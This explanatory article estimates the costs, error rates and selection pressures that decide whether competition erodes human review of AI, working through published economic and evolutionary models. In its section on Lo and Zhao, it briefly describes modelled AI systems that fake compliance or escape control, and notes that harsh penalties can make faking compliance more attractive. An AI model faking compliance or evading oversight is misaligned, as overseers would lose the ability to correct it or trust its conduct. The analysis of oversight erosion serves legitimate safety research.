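# Estimating the quantities that decide whether competition removes human oversight of AI

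## The question the models ask and the quantities they need

Human oversight of an AI system, or review for short, means that a person checks the system's output or action and can stop or change it before it takes effect. For example, an employee might check software's reading of an invoice, a contract it has drafted or a payment it has proposed. Since about 2023, some AI researchers have argued that competition will push firms to give up review, even when their managers would prefer to keep it. Economists have since put versions of this argument into formal models. Whether review survives in those models depends on a few quantities: what it costs, how often AI systems and people err, who pays for the errors, what speed is worth, how strongly a market rewards cheaper firms, and how easily rivals can take customers.

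The argument has five steps.

1. An AI system does a task that a customer pays for.
2. The firm has a person check the result before it takes effect.
3. The check costs money, mostly wages, and it makes the customer or the next stage of the work wait.
4. A rival runs a comparable system without the check. Its costs are lower and its results arrive sooner, so it can charge less or keep a larger margin.
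5. Customers move to the rival, or other firms notice its margins and copy it. Either way, people check a smaller share of the work.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which overseers check AI outputs carefully at first, months or years pass in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks to save effort, and companies that keep them lose to competitors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that hand over control, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes selection through copying, pointing out that natural selection needs only variants that differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that rival companies already imitate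 the most successful AI systems.

These authors argue for the direction of the pressure but leave its size open, and their argument depends on that size. If a check costs the firm less than the errors it prevents, it is not a handicap, and the argument fails at step 3. If the check is a handicap but customers hardly react to price or cannot easily change supplier, the argument fails at step 5. Step 5 depends on two quantities. Selection strength (σ) is how much faster a firm's market share grows per year for each unit of cost advantage, with the advantage expressed as a share of revenue. Market contestability is how easily entrants and rivals can win an incumbent's customers.

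*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress in accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. This matters for step 3 because if AI systems stopped becoming more reliable, the errors that make checking worthwhile today would remain.

### Approving, monitoring and setting goals

Forms of human oversight of AI differ in cost. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by what happens when the person does nothing. If the system waits, the person is a gate, usually called a "human in the loop". If the system goes ahead unless the person interrupts or overrides it, the person is a switch, or "human on the loop". In the paper's example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate. The car also picks its own route unless the driver overrides it,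 so for that task the driver is a switch. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than anyone could intervene, so the driver can only adjust settings beforehand, such as the trigger's sensitivity.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" to describe a person who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Human oversight as defined above includes the gate, and also the switch if the person can act in time. It excludes the person over the loop, because that person never sees an individual output before it takes effect.

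A gate delays every task, while a switch adds almost no delay. One person can watch many tasks at once but will probably catch fewer errors in each. A market could therefore lose most of its oversight without any firm dismissing its reviewers, because firms replace approvals with monitoring and monitoring with settings. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described approval by a person as the current default, and many expected the first of these shifts, from approval to monitoring, as confidence in the systems grew. Cost does not decide the matter in defence surveillance, where, according to the interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do.

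An approval gate also doesn't guarantee that anyone is really checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after repeated requests from an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself). They also cite automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A firm may therefore pay the full cost of a reviewer who corrects few errors, and any comparison of the costs and benefits of review has to account for this.

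### The cost of checking, net of what it saves

The quantities internal to the firm fit into one accounting identity:

**k = h + vd − [qe − r(1−e)]L**

Here k is the net oversight penalty per task. Oversight puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage when k is positive and lowers its costs when k is negative. The identity is this reference's own simplification of what the published models share, and it assumes that a false override costs as much as an error by the AI system.

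| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | Review cost | What the firm spends on human checking per task, mainly the reviewer's time multiplied by the wage | $10 |
| vd | Delay cost | The waiting time that review adds (d) multiplied by what a unit of time is worth to the firm (v) | $0 |
| e | AI error rate | The share of tasks on which the AI's unreviewed output is wrong in a way that causes loss | 5% |
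| q | Catch rate | The share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects | 60% |
| r | False override rate | The share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer makes wrong | 1% |
| L | Borne loss | The part of the damage from an error that falls on the firm itself, not on customers or the public | $500 |

The bracket comes from comparing the firm's expected losses with and without review. Without review, the firm loses eL per task on average. With review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed, a share e(1−q) of all tasks, and those the reviewer introduced, a share r(1−e). Subtracting both shares from the original error rate e gives qe − r(1−e), the net share of tasks that review corrects.

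Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a rule of nearly the same form for software that reads bank statements and invoices. Review has the lower expected loss exactly when it costs less than the reduction in the error rate multiplied by the loss per error. If the error rate after review is e(1−q) + r(1−e), Lonkar's condition becomes k < 0 with no delay cost.

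The informal argument tends to include only part of this sum. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, picture people losing control through a series of small decisions, "each justified by time saved or costs reduced". Those savings are vd and h. The bracketed term counts against them, and a firm that overlooks it may cut review that was worth more than it cost.

In the example, an AI system with a 5% error rate gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these but spoils 9.5 of the 950 correct outputs, a net reduction of 20.5 errors. This saves the firm $10,250, and the review costs $10,000. Per task, review prevents $10.25 of loss and costs $10, so k = −$0.25 and oversight just pays for itself.

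If the system now improves until it errs on 2% of tasks, with everything else unchanged, it makes 20 errors. The reviewer corrects 12 of them but spoils 9.8 of the 980 correct outputs. The net gain is 2.2 errors, or $1,100, and the checking still costs $10,000. Review therefore prevents $1.10 of loss per task, and k = $8.90. On a task that sells for $100, that is 8.9% of revenue, and a rival without reviewers could lower its price by that much. Review has become less valuable because the system makes fewer errors, although the reviewer is as accurate as before. The same change happens in Hendrycks's story, where overseers come to look like an expense after long stretches without the need for correction.

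If the AI's error rate falls far enough, review does harm. The bracket is zero when qe = r(1−e), or e = r/(q+r), which is 1.6% in the example. Below that rate, review adds more errors than it removes. At an error rate of 1%, the system makes 10 errors in 1,000 tasks. The reviewer corrects 6 of them but spoils 9.9 correct outputs, leaving 13.9 errors instead of 10. Review would still do harm if it were free and instant, and a larger L would increase the harm. This result depends heavily on the assumption about false overrides. If a false override costs the firm only half as much as an AI error, the threshold drops to about 0.8%. That might be the case if a wrongly refused payment is easier to put right than a wrongly released one.

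The example also holds h fixed while the AI system improves, which is probably too pessimistic about review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check. More checking raises the chance of finding an error, with diminishing returns, and the worker stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. With Lijo's illustrative figures (five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it, 600 minutes of damage if it escapes), the best checking time is about nine minutes per task at an error rate of 5% and about four minutes at 2%. Review therefore takes less time as the system improves, but the catch rate also falls, from roughly 83% to 58%. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, the worker does best not to check. This threshold reflects the value of the worker's time, not false overrides, which Lijo leaves out by assuming that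 repaired drafts are sound.

Lijo's figure of 600 minutes covers all the damage from an escaped error, and he notes that someone other than the worker often bears it. A firm that follows its own interest counts only the loss it bears itself. If a quarter of the damage, 150 minutes, fell on the firm, then by the same formula it would stop checking at an error rate of about 3.6%, more than four times the threshold if it bore all the damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* around the same divergence, where deploying unverified AI systems becomes rational for the firm while the risk spreads to others.

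The figures above are averages over all tasks, but a firm can choose to review only some of them. Lonkar's framework sends a document to a person only when the software's confidence score falls below a threshold, and the identity applies to any such subset, using that subset's error rate. Suppose that in the improved system above, 15 of the 20 errors are among the 100 tasks with the lowest confidence. The error rate there is 15%, review prevents $40.75 of loss per task, and k = −$30.75. Competition would then remove review from the other 900 tasks but keep it for these 100, provided the system's confidence tracks its errors.

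### When a parameter decides the result

A parameter decides a model's conclusion when that conclusion changes somewhere within the parameter's plausible range. Checking this requires knowing where the break-even point lies and how wide the plausible range is. Economists who appraise public projects call the break-even point a switching value, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on the subject.

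For the sign of k, the break-even points in the worked example are as follows, with one quantity changed at a time.

| Quantity and starting value | Break-even at e = 5% | Break-even at e = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost, $10 | $10.25 | $1.10 |
| Catch rate, 60% | 59% | None: at 100%, k is still $4.90 |
| False override rate, 1% | 1.05% | None: at 0%, k is still $4.00 |
| Borne loss, $500 | $488 | $4,545 |

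At an error rate of 5%, the example is so close to break-even that a small change in any row reverses the result, as does a delay cost above 25 cents. At 2%, better reviewing cannot make oversight profitable. Even a reviewer who caught every error and spoiled nothing would only break even, because the errors cost the firm no more than the reviewer does. Much cheaper review or a much larger loss borne by the firm could still reverse the result. A loss of $4,545 might be far-fetched for a misread invoice but ordinary for a wrong drug dose, so the size of the loss can decide the result in one industry and be irrelevant in another.

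A positive k means only that oversight is a handicap. Selection strength and contestability determine how fast that handicap drives oversight out of a market, and either could be the deciding parameter even if everyone agreed on k.

Two simulations from 2026 show the difference between a parameter that changes the size of a result and one that determines whether the result holds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models AI checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme. Its baseline assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. Raising that share from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the target from 17 to 21 when staff review only flagged cases, and from 24 to 27 when ordinary review continues alongside, so the combined approach stays ahead throughout. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models institutions whose human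 reviewers face a growing number of AI-generated submissions. Limiting submissions and attaching a cost to each one delays overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening supervision. That advantage disappears if the effect of the cost wears off within about six years, so relying on the three-year estimate requires knowing how fast the effect wears off.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring a catch rate directly by planting known faults in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer finds. It also proposes comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the ground that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. Lonkar asks firms to record correct outputs that reviewers changed unnecessarily, which would provide most of the data needed to estimate r. A catch rate from one team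 on one kind of document may not carry over to another, and reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual.

When a quantity hasn't been measured, an author can try several values and report how the results change. Lijo publishes a break-even time instead of assuming how long an escaped error takes to deal with. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. This is an honest way to handle an unknown, but it doesn't replace a measurement. Similarly, trying correction rates between 60% and 100% shows how much the answer depends on the reviewers in the food-assistance offices, but not how many errors they actually correct.

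## How published models turn parameters into outcomes

Formal models of competition and AI safety each include only some of the quantities above, and usually one or two of these determine the result. Some models describe companies or countries racing to develop a powerful AI system, where "safety" means precautions during development. Others describe people and firms using existing systems, which is where human review takes place. The race models give the most precise thresholds, but they least resemble a firm's decision about whether someone should read an invoice.

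### Short races, where speed matters and the cost of safety hardly does

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two players racing to be first with a dominant AI system in some field. A player who follows safety procedures needs W rounds to finish and pays a safety cost c in each round. A player who ignores them avoids this cost and works s times as fast, finishing in W/s rounds. In every round, the players also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is split if they tie. An unsafe player has a probability p_r of losing everything it has earned to a disaster. It also has a probability p_fo of being found out in each round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

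The players belong to a population of 100 whose members copy one another. The chance that one player copies another is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other player earns and β is the imitation strength. At β = 0 the chance is 1/2 regardless of earnings, and at high β players nearly always copy whoever earns more. A strategy counts as selected when it is more likely to take over a population of its opponents than its opponents are to take over a population that uses it.

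In a short race the prize, spread over the rounds it takes to win, is far larger than the market revenue, so only the prize matters. Two safe players get half a prize each. Two unsafe players also get half each, but they get it s times sooner and keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Per round, the unsafe pair therefore earns s(1 − p_r) times as much as the safe pair, and safety is better for both when

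**p_r > 1 − 1/s**

Selection depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of opponent. A safe player wins half a prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins two halves against a safe player and one against its own kind, which makes three, each worth s(1 − p_r) as much per round. Safety is selected only when one half-prize is worth more than those three:

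**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)**

The paper assumes a speed advantage of s = 1.5, which puts the thresholds for disaster risk at 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, both players would earn more if both were safe, but imitation leads the population to ignore safety. Above 0.78, safety spreads without regulation. Below 0.33, the players do better as a group by taking the risk. A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds and brings them closer together. At s = 3, they are 0.67 and 0.89.

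The safety cost c appears in neither formula, but safety still puts a player at a disadvantage here because it takes time. In terms of the identity for k, the delay cost vd determines the outcome of a short race, and the review cost h hardly affects it.

"Better for both" is also a narrow claim, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff. Harm to customers or the public counts only if it reduces what the players earn. Including the rest of that harm would lower the first threshold without changing the second, which would widen the range in which competition produces the worse outcome.

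### Long races, where the cost of safety returns

As the number of rounds grows, the prize spread over them shrinks towards nothing and the market revenue takes over. Suppose that nobody detects unsafe conduct. Two safe players then earn b/2 − c each per round, and two unsafe players earn (1 − p_r)b/2 on average. Safety is better for both when

**p_r > 2c/b**

This is the condition k < 0 written in different symbols, because p_r·b/2 is the expected loss that safety prevents and c is the cost of safety. With detection, the condition becomes p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), which is easier to meet because unsafe players lose some of their revenue.

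For a player who is always safe to be selected over one who is always unsafe, again without detection, the disaster risk must satisfy

**p_r > [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(1 + 3s)]**

The table applies these formulas to three levels of safety cost. It uses the paper's values for the market (b = 4), the prize (10,000) and the speed advantage (1.5). It covers a short race of 100 rounds and a very long race, both with no detection.

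| Safety cost c | As a share of a safe player's revenue | Short race: safety better for both above | Short race: safety selected above | Long race: safety better for both above | Long race: safety selected above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 (the paper's value) | 50% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Tripling the cost of safety moves the short-race thresholds by about a percentage point, but in the long race it triples one threshold and doubles the other. In this paper, whether cheaper review would save human oversight therefore depends on whether the race is short or long.

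Speed still matters in the long race because the faster player takes a larger share of the market. At s = 1, when neither player is faster, the selection threshold is 2c/b, which is also the threshold at which safety becomes better for both players. So without a speed advantage, the strategy that spreads in a long race between these two is also the one that is better for both players.

In the earlier example of a $10 check on a $100 task, review costs 10% of revenue, so both firms do better by reviewing when it prevents losses above 10% of revenue. But if the rival without review is 1.5 times as fast, a firm that always reviews is selected only when those losses exceed 27%. Making review free would lower that threshold only to 18%, because the faster rival would still take 60% of the market. At an error rate of 5%, review in the example saved 10.25%, well below both thresholds.

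Han and colleagues also include a conditional player, who starts out safe and then copies its opponent's previous move. In the long race, this player has a much lower threshold of c/b, or 0.25 with the paper's values. This threshold looks too low, because the payoff table applies no disaster risk to a conditional player facing an unsafe one. The paper makes a player's disaster risk proportional to the share of rounds it plays unsafely, and in that match the conditional player plays unsafely in every round but the first. With the risk included, the threshold rises to 2c/b. Conditional safety would then be selected exactly when safety is better for both players, which is still encouraging for firms that can see what their rivals do.

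In the long race, with the paper's values, a probability of about 0.49 per round of detecting unsafe play is enough for the always-safe player to be selected, even if disasters never happen. This result follows from the assumption that when an unsafe player is found out, all customers go to its safe rival for that round. Han and colleagues conclude that a long race can produce too much safety, and that policy should encourage risk-taking in some cases. Their conclusion depends on excluding the public from the measure of social welfare.

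Whether a race counts as short depends on how the prize compares with ordinary revenue. With a disaster risk of 0.6 and a 10% chance of detection, the always-safe player is selected only if the prize is worth less than about 12% of the market revenue earned over the whole race. A fairly modest prize can therefore keep a race in the regime where speed dominates.

None of these numbers comes from data. Han and colleagues build a model because, they say, data describing the race are hard to get. Setting c = 1 and b = 4 means that safety takes half of a safe player's revenue, and they give no evidence for that. The imitation strength, β = 0.1, is the model's closest equivalent to selection strength σ, but the two are hard to compare because β depends on the units of payoff. At this value, a player copies someone who earns 1 unit more with a probability of 52%, and someone who earns 50 more with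 a probability of 99%. Since payoffs are tens of times larger in the short race than in the long one, the same β means that players nearly always copy a higher earner in the short race and copy almost at random in the long one. β affects only how reliably the population ends up on the side that the selection thresholds predict, not where the thresholds are.

### Verification limited by human time

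Catalini and colleagues model the use of AI across a range of tasks, and give each task two costs. The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing grows. The cost to verify is

**wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ reviewer's experience**

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage. It has a person verify the result when verifying it costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. These two comparisons divide work into four zones.

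| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people verify it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody verifies it |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

Whether a task is verified depends mostly on how long its outcome takes to appear. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. If an outcome takes ten times as long to appear, the reviewer needs ten times the experience, or the firm ten times the budget, for the task to remain verified. Catalini and colleagues' cost to verify is therefore broader than the review cost h. It includes the cost of being responsible for a result while nobody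 knows whether it is right, so timing reviewers would measure only part of it.

The paper's main result is that as computing grows, every task eventually becomes cheap to automate, while the share of AI work that people verify cannot exceed the share they can afford to verify. The proof takes only a few lines because the model nearly assumes this result by having computing growth lower the cost of automation but not the cost of verification. Verification could keep pace if better monitoring tools revealed errors sooner or let one reviewer cover more work. The outcome depends on how fast the cost of verification falls compared with the cost of automation, and the model does not estimate either rate.

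Using AI to verify AI would make the cost of checking fall with the cost of computing as well. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this and consider it dangerous, since a checker built like the system it checks would tend to miss the same errors. They represent the danger by a correlation penalty that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift from what people intended. They assume the penalty is much larger than one but don't give it a value, although its size determines whether cheap automated checking helps or does harm in their model.

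A second mechanism works through experience, which people gain from routine work or deliberate practice and lose over time. If automation halves the hours spent on routine work and nobody replaces them with practice, experience eventually settles at half its former level. With wages fixed, the cost to verify then doubles. But elsewhere the paper supposes that wages rise more than proportionally with experience, in which case losing experience lowers the cost. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, halving experience lowers the cost to verify by about 29%. So whether the cost rises or falls depends on how steeply pay rises with a reviewer's experience, which wage data could help to settle.

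Competition and liability enter the model through the verification budget. In an extension, the firm sets this budget by weighing the cost of verification against the liability it expects from unverified work that goes wrong. The budget rises with the liability per failure and the amount of AI work the firm deploys, and falls as the firm's AI systems become better aligned with what people want. The error rate and the borne loss have effects in the same directions in the identity for k. If liability falls to zero, the budget drops to its minimum and the firm verifies almost nothing.

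The model's measurability gap can understate how much automated work goes unchecked. The gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that 50% of tasks are cheap to automate, 60% are affordable to verify, and 30% are both. The gap is −10%, so there is no pressure to drift in the model's alignment equation, yet 20% of all tasks are automated and unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unverified share creates the risk, and use the gap as a convenient proxy for it. It would be better to measure the unverified share directly when collecting data.

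The core model also leaves out competition between firms for customers. It takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing as given. It can therefore indicate which tasks are likely to lose human verification, but not how quickly a firm that kept verifying them would lose customers.

### Rarer failures and dependence on AI

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations that affect each other's growth. AI systems of the same family share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and people may then restore some of them. If people mostly restore the systems that have been useful to them, useful behaviour insures the AI family against these failures. In the simplest case, natural selection favours a share p/c of useful behaviour, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the chance of a shared failure and c is the fraction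 of its resources that an AI system gives up by being useful.

An appendix turns the same reasoning round and asks how much independence from AI selection would preserve among humans. People who keep the ability to manage without AI have fewer offspring in normal times, by a fraction c_H. People who rely on AI pay no such cost, but if the AI systems fail, they have no offspring at all. Failures occur with probability p_H in each human generation. The share of independence with the highest long-run growth is

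**p_H/c_H**, up to a maximum of one.

As AI systems fail less often, p_H falls and selection favours more dependence on them. This matters for oversight because Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to penalise AI systems is proportional to the share of people who can do without them. With their illustrative values, that share must be at least 40% for AI systems that serve people to outgrow systems that serve themselves.

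A fivefold drop in the failure rate can reverse the outcome. Lo and Zhao put the number of AI generations per human generation at 25 to 120 today. With 50 AI generations and their value of 0.3 for the cost of independence, a 1% probability of failure in each AI generation gives about a 39% chance of at least one failure per human generation, and selection favours full independence. If the failure rate is 0.2%, that chance is about 9.5%, and the favoured share of independence is 32%, which is too low to maintain control.

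Rarer errors also made review less valuable in the invoice example, but for a different reason. When p_H is 0.12 and c_H is 0.3, independent people have 0.7 offspring on average and dependent people have 0.88, so maximising the average would mean keeping no one independent. Selection still favours lineages in which 40% of people are independent, because a lineage that relies entirely on AI dies out at the first failure. A firm has a similar reason to keep some human capacity if one AI failure could put it out of business, but not if its AI system makes many small, unrelated errors, since their total is fairly predictable.

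The result also requires the failure to be nearly total. If dependent people still had 20% of their usual offspring during a failure, the same growth formula would put the favoured share of independence at about 5% instead of 40%, and if they had 25%, the favoured share would be zero. The severity of AI failures therefore matters as much as their frequency, but the appendix considers only the maximum severity.

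Lo and Zhao model errors in evaluating AI systems that can comply, ignore people's wishes, fake compliance or escape control. In their example, people misjudge a system 10% of the time, and genuine compliance prevails only if the penalty for misbehaviour is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. A weaker penalty doesn't deter misbehaviour, and a stronger one makes faking compliance more attractive because honest systems still get punished by mistake. This error rate is similar to the false override rate r, because in both cases mistakes about good behaviour reduce the value of checking.

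Lo and Zhao describe their parameters as illustrative and say that nobody has a record of events matching their definition of a shared AI failure. For the main model, they drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters to see how often selection produces enough useful behaviour to keep the human population from shrinking. It did so in 2.4% of draws under the baseline ranges and in 99.7% after they made four of the ranges more favourable. The model can therefore support almost any conclusion until someone measures its inputs, and neither percentage should be read as a real-world probability.

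### Letting AI do the work

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using generative AI. Complement users take suggestions but produce the work themselves, while substitute users give the system a little input and let it produce most of the output. In the model, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. They typically fall short of that person's skill by some learning error, and their results vary around that lower level. Both kinds of AI use reduce the error and the variation. The main comparison assumes that complement use cuts the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, and that substitute use cuts both by 50%.

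In Zhong and colleagues' model, substitute use takes over because people copy those who are more skilled than themselves. A population of complement users does worse at first but overtakes a population of substitute users after 18 generations of learning, because its greater variation occasionally produces exceptional results that others can learn from. Competition between individuals therefore selects the approach that is worse for everyone in the long run. Complement use can survive if people learn mainly within their own group and the groups compete with one another.

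The result depends on the size of the learning error relative to the variation. In the distribution the model uses, average skill equals the best person's skill, minus the learning error, plus about 0.58 times the variation parameter. With the assumed reductions, substitute use gives the higher average only when the learning error exceeds about 0.87 times that parameter. On a task that is easy to learn but has highly varied results, complement use would win even without competing groups. By this calculation, some values of the other learning parameters must affect more than the speed of selection, although Zhong and colleagues report that they affect only the speed.

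The model describes complement use rather than human oversight, since it has no reviewer, cost of checking or loss from errors. But it includes a benefit of keeping people involved that k omits, because k counts only the errors a reviewer catches today. If involvement also leads to better methods years later, a firm that considered only k would end that involvement too soon.

### From races to ordinary markets

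Han and colleagues model the development of AI, as does an earlier paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the earlier model, teams give up safety for a better chance of finishing first, and the danger depends on how many teams there are, how hostile they are and what they know about each other. The models by Catalini and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues concern the use of AI. Lo and Zhao model whole populations, and only their appendix on human independence covers something like a decision a firm might face about oversight.

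The short-race thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 shouldn't be applied to firms that use AI for everyday work, because the thresholds come from a contest in which the winner gets a huge one-time prize and the loser gets almost nothing. A firm that processes invoices more slowly than its rival may lose some customers one month, but it can compete for them again the next. A short race might still describe a market in which the first firm to reach a large scale keeps its customers for good.

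The long-race formula carries over better if its parameters are redefined. The safety cost becomes review cost as a share of revenue. Firms pay for precautions during development largely once per product, but they pay for review on every task, so figures for one are a poor guide to the other. The disaster risk becomes the share of revenue that a firm loses to errors review would have prevented. The speed advantage, s, becomes the extra market share that a firm gains by not waiting for a person. Han and colleagues assume that market share is proportional to speed, which may be roughly right for customer support and quite wrong for annual audits. If customers don't care about the delay, s is effectively 1 and the conflict between profitable review and competitive survival disappears.

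| Model | Subject | Parameter that carries the result | Value assumed | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short race | Developing AI | Speed advantage from ignoring safety, compared with disaster risk | 1.5 times as fast; disaster risk varied from 0 to 1 | None |
| Han and colleagues, long race | Developing AI | Safety cost as a share of revenue, and the chance of detection | 50% of a safe player's revenue; detection varied from 0 to 1 | None |
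| Catalini and colleagues | Using AI | How fast the cost to verify falls compared with the cost to automate | No number; computing lowers only the cost to automate | None for the rates; historical cases as illustrations |
| Catalini and colleagues, choice of budget | Using AI | Liability the firm expects for unverified work | No number | None |
| Lo and Zhao, appendix on independence | Depending on AI | Chance of an AI failure divided by the cost of independence | Failure rates of 1% and 0.2% per AI generation; cost of 30% | None; the values are illustrative |
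| Zhong and colleagues | Using AI | Gain in accuracy compared with loss of variation | Error reduced by 20% or 50%; variation by 5% or 50% | Studies support the direction of the effects; the sizes are assumptions |

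## What human review costs

Han and colleagues had to assume a figure for the cost of safety. For firms that use AI in everyday work, review cost (h) has parts that someone could measure:

**h = share of tasks checked × (minutes per check × wage per minute + share rejected × cost of redoing the task) + upkeep**

Upkeep is what the firm spends to keep its reviewers skilled and attentive. In the invoice example, the $10 covered the full cost of review, because correcting a misread number takes seconds. But when the AI system has written a long report, redoing it can cost more than checking it.

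The share of tasks checked is the easiest part to change, but how a firm chooses those tasks matters more. The invoice system errs on 2% of tasks. Checking every task costs $10 per task and leaves a net oversight penalty (k) of $8.90. Checking a random tenth costs $1 averaged over all tasks and prevents a tenth of the losses that full checking would, so k is $0.89. Random sampling shrinks the penalty in proportion to the share checked, so it cannot change the penalty's sign. If the firm instead checks the tenth with the lowest confidence scores, which contained 15 of the 20 errors in the earlier example, h is still $1 but k is −$3.08.

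In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that a similar policy works best. It automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Most of the gain comes from the automation, and showing people the prediction adds almost nothing.

### Review and rework in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides review times for office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or presentation. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human versions without knowing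 which was which.

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of these 220 tasks, at a cost of $361. Assessing a finished piece of work took 109 minutes and cost $86. The experts reported their own times, which colleagues checked, and software timed the graders. Patwardhan et al. calculated the costs by multiplying these times by median wages.

They then consider an expert who asks the AI system for a result, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

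**M + R + (1 − w)H**

where M is the cost of running the AI system, R the cost of review, H the cost of doing the task by hand, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's version. The same formula gives the expected time if minutes replace dollars. For GPT-5, w was 39% and M was less than a dollar, so the expected cost is about $1 + $86 + $220 = $307, or 15% less than an expert working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the cost approaches (M + R)/w, about $222.

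Both strategies save money only when w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 24% here. GPT-4o's w was 12.5%, so using it once and reviewing the result cost 11% more than not using it at all.

These savings are relative to an expert working without AI. A firm also has to worry about a rival that sells GPT-5's output unchecked, which costs less than a dollar to produce. Review and rework add $306 per task to the firm's costs compared with that rival's, before counting the errors they prevent.

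AI systems have since improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that graders rated GPT‑5.5's work as good as or better than the expert's in 84.9% of comparisons. OpenAI did not publish new review times with this score, so the table applies the formula to the new rate and the earlier $86. The new rate includes ties, which the paper's definition of w excludes, but a firm would have no reason to redo work that matches an expert's.

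| | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT‑5.5 (April 2026) | AI whose work never needs redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs good enough | 39% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Review | $86 | $86 | $86 |
| Rework | $220 | $55 | $0 |
| Review and rework together | $306 | $141 | $86 |
| Review as a share of the two | 28% | 61% | 100% |

Better AI removes the rework but not the review. An $86 review is 24% of revenue if customers still pay $361 for the task, and 61% if competition has pushed the price down to about $141. Selection strength depends on cost advantage as a share of revenue, so a review with a fixed dollar cost becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI makes the rest of the work cheaper.

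The $86 is only a rough proxy for what a firm would spend. The graders compared at least two versions and wrote detailed justifications, while a reviewer in a firm would look at one and approve it or send it back. But choosing the better of two reports is easier than making sure a report has no serious mistakes. Part of the cost would also exist without AI, because supervisors commonly check people's work too, as Patwardhan and colleagues note.

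The rework figure is probably too high. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. A firm that redid only those would spend about $64 per task on rework instead of $220.

### Checks that take minutes

Checks on routine cases are much shorter. In the US food-assistance programme, experienced staff can check a benefit decision before the payment goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* cites a state where they needed less than 5 minutes per case to check earned and unearned income, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. The paper's simulation assumes $40 an hour in wages and benefits, which makes the cost roughly $3 to $5 per case. These reviewers search case files for errors in caseworkers' decisions, so the cost of overseeing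 an AI system may differ.

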